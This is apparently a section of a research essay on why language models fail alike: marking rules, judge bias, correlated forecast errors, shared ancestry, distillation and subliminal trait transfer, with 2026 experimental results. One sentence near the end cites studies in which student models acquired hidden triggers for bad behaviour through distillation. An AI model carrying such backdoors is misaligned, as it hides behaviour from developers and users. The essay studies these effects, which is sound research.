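#### Answer options and marking rules

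The all-wrong rate also depends on the question format. Removing the answer options from 79 science questions raised the rate from about zero to 12.7%, while average accuracy fell from 66% to 51% on the questions and models common to both formats. Guessing alone could keep the rate near zero when there are options, because if 52 models guessed independently among four options, the chance that all of them would miss a given question is less than one in a million.

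In the version without options, five language models judged whether each answer matched the official one, and the majority decided. The all-wrong rate was 24.1% if all five judges had to accept an answer and 3.8% if one was enough. The models, questions and answers were the same in both cases, so the marking rule alone changed the rate about sixfold.

Judges can also hide a shared failure by making the same mistake as the models they assess. Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge other models' answers without seeing the official ones. Each judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, even after controlling for accuracy. Chen's judges had the official answers, which should reduce this problem.

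### Six questions with the same wrong answer

Reading the questions can reveal causes that the counts don't show. Liu gave four models (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) 198 science questions from the same collection that Chen used. On six questions, all four gave the same answer, which the grader marked wrong. This count excludes questions that all four got wrong without giving the same answer, so it is not the all-wrong rate.

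Two of the six answers were correct. In one case, the models gave the right two pH values in a sentence instead of the expected format. In the other, they wrote "1, 2, and 4" where the key had "1, 2, 4". The table gives the remaining four.

| Subject of the question | The models' answer | Official answer |
|---|---|---|
| Heat of formation of a compound | 1900 kJ/mol | 11.44 kJ/g |
| Absorption line from a distant source | Based on the 21 cm line of hydrogen | Cold atomic interstellar medium |
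| Revolutions of a particle in an accelerator | 2500 | 3536 |
| Product of a reaction with fluorine | The compound, without part of its three-dimensional structure | The compound with its full three-dimensional structure |

Liu attributes these four to conventions that all the models had learned, such as giving heats of formation per mole. This would be a data cause if the convention came from textbooks in the training data. But 1900 kJ/mol and 11.44 kJ/g are the same quantity in different units, so the first answer is wrong only if the question asked for a value per gram. An unclear question may also explain the missing structural details. Answer options would have shown which unit to use and how much detail to give.

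The accelerator question is a better candidate for a shared mistake. The official answer is almost exactly $\sqrt2$ times the models' answer, which suggests that the four models made a different assumption about the physics rather than making separate arithmetic errors.

There may be more marking errors outside these six. The grader accepted only 36.9% of the panel's majority answers, whereas the best model in Chen's multiple-choice version scored 84.6%. The models and questions were not identical, but the gap is large enough that the grader may have been too strict.

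### Forecasting errors measured against the same outcome

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of various events. It defined each model's error as its forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The models' errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, which looks like strong evidence that language models err together. Some answers may have been in the training data, but removing 154 suspicious-looking questions barely changed the average correlation, from 0.77 to 0.78.

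There is a problem with this measure, because both errors in a pair contain the same outcome. Suppose two models choose forecasts at random, independently of each other and of what happens. If the forecasts have variance $v$ and the outcomes have variance $w$, the correlation between the errors is

$$\frac{w}{w+v}.$$

When half the events happen, $w$ is 0.25. If the forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.2, $v$ is 0.04 and the correlation is 0.86. Two random number generators could therefore produce a higher correlation than any pair of models in the study. Real forecasts are related to the outcomes, which changes the calculation, but a high correlation does not by itself show that models share a bias. Comparing forecasts separately for events that happened and events that did not would remove the problem.

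A similar problem may affect a test by Kim and colleagues in which 20 models rated how well résumés fit job descriptions. The test measured error as the model's rating minus a person's rating, so any mistake by that person would appear in every model's error.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* offers some evidence that the biases came from human writing, though it does not test its three proposed explanations of the correlation against each other. Across five subjects, the models' average errors had a correlation of 0.87 with those of people forecasting before ChatGPT existed. For technology, the people overestimated the probability of events by 0.250 and the models by 0.249.

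This is weak support for a data cause. With only five subjects, a correlation that high could be due to chance, and the technology figure for people comes from just 16 questions. People and models were also judged against the same outcomes, so if several technology events unexpectedly failed to happen, both would appear to have overestimated technology, even if neither had learned anything from the other.

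### Common ancestry

Models from different companies can also have undisclosed connections. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 both missed about 22% of the questions. Kim and colleagues found that the two models gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those, differing on about four of roughly 3,100. By comparison, two Meta models with a known common origin agreed on 97%.

Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. Ordinary overlap in web text would probably not produce such close agreement, since models with much more in common agree less. The two may have the same weights, or the leaderboard may have recorded one model's answers under both names. In either case, finding a failure in both models would be little better evidence than finding it twice in one.

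Shared ancestry is a *confounder*, a hidden factor that can make two models fail alike and mislead people about the cause. The link may be a shared base model, common web text, or *distillation*, in which a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher).

Distillation can turn an architecture cause into a data cause. Suppose a teacher's architecture makes it fail at some task, and a student with a different architecture learns to imitate the wrong answers. The two models now share a failure despite their different architectures, which would normally count against an architecture cause. The student's failure does come from its training data, since removing the imitated answers would remove the failure, but the teacher's still comes from its architecture. Someone who compared the two models without knowing about the distillation would probably attribute the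 teacher's failure to data as well.

### Traits passed on through unrelated data

A student model can even acquire traits from data that seems unrelated to them. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this effect, called *subliminal learning*, in 2025. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a student on the numbers, which contained no references to cats, and the student sometimes developed the same obsession. The effect appeared reliably in several of OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and in a Qwen model.

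According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Cloud and colleagues found that a trait passed from teacher to student only when the two shared a base model. If so, the trait needed both the teacher's data and the right starting weights, which is an interaction between data and another shared cause.

A simplified calculation shows why starting weights matter. Suppose that the teacher and student start from the same weights, and that giving the teacher its trait changes its weights by a small amount $\Delta$. Its outputs on some text then change by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ is a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight. Now the student takes one small training step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Its weights change by $\eta J^{T}J\Delta$. To see whether this change goes in the teacher's direction, take the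 product of the two changes:

$$\Delta\cdot(\eta J^{T}J\Delta)=\eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2.$$

This is never negative, so the student does not move away from the teacher, whatever the text is about. A student with different starting weights has a different $J$, so it may move away.

Later tests give conflicting results on how strict the requirement is. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether preferences for cats, dogs and tigers would transfer between an OLMo model and a Qwen model, in both directions. The largest increase was for dogs, from 11.9% to 13.2%, and the preference weakened in four of the six tests. The paper concludes that the traits did not transfer.

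Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, looked for smaller effects with many more training runs. They compared small models from the Pythia and OLMo families, some of which shared initial random weights, training data order or training corpus. They measured each student's probability of naming the teacher's favourite animal and compared it with that of control students, which were trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. The table gives the share of students whose probability was higher than every control's, and the median increase in probability among those students only.

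| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, same initial weights, different text | 37% | 2.1 points |
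| OLMo, different initial weights, same text | 48% | 3.4 points |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

In all nine comparisons, students beat every control much more often than expected by chance, so a shared base is not necessary, though it makes the effect much stronger and more reliable. The medians overstate the typical effect because they leave out the students that did not beat the controls. An experiment with fewer runs could easily miss effects this small, which may explain the negative result for OLMo and Qwen. Tang and colleagues describe the comparison between Pythia and OLMo as a change of architecture, but both are transformers, and their training data and tokenizers differ too.

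The results also show that a data cause can be hard to find. Tang and colleagues counted how often the teacher used each number and generated new sequences with the same frequencies but no other pattern. These sequences still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference in Pythia, compared with 5% to 36% in OLMo. Someone who searched the student's training data for mentions of animals would find nothing, because part of the cause was a slight excess of certain numbers.

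These experiments concern preferences, and a tendency to make a particular mistake might be easier or harder to pass on. The effect is not limited to favourite animals, however. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* cites other studies in which students acquired abilities and hidden triggers for bad behaviour in this way. Traits also have more opportunity to pass between unrelated models when a teacher's outputs contain ordinary text instead of numbers. Tang and colleagues cite two studies that found transfer between model families through filtered text.

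### Inferences when the training data is secret

An outsider who doesn't know the training data can learn more from whether two models give the same wrong answers than from how often they miss the same questions. If they give the same wrong answer to nearly every question they both miss, as the Google and Writer models did, they probably have a close common origin. Moderate agreement is much harder to interpret, because tempting wrong options, errors in the answer key, shared web text and similar architectures can all produce it.

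Choosing model pairs carefully would help separate data causes from architecture causes. The models Kim and colleagues studied include a 7-billion-parameter Falcon3 transformer and a Mamba model of about the same size from the same developer. If the developer trained both on similar data, comparing them would be closer to the matched comparison of Pythia and Mamba than comparing models from different companies would be.

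Researchers can also look for the same failure in an open model with public training data, such as OLMo or Pythia. They can search that data for a likely cause, change the relevant examples and retrain the model. If the failure disappears on new questions, the data was a cause in the open model. Similar data would then be a plausible cause in the commercial model too, but only its developer could confirm that by checking the training data and retraining.
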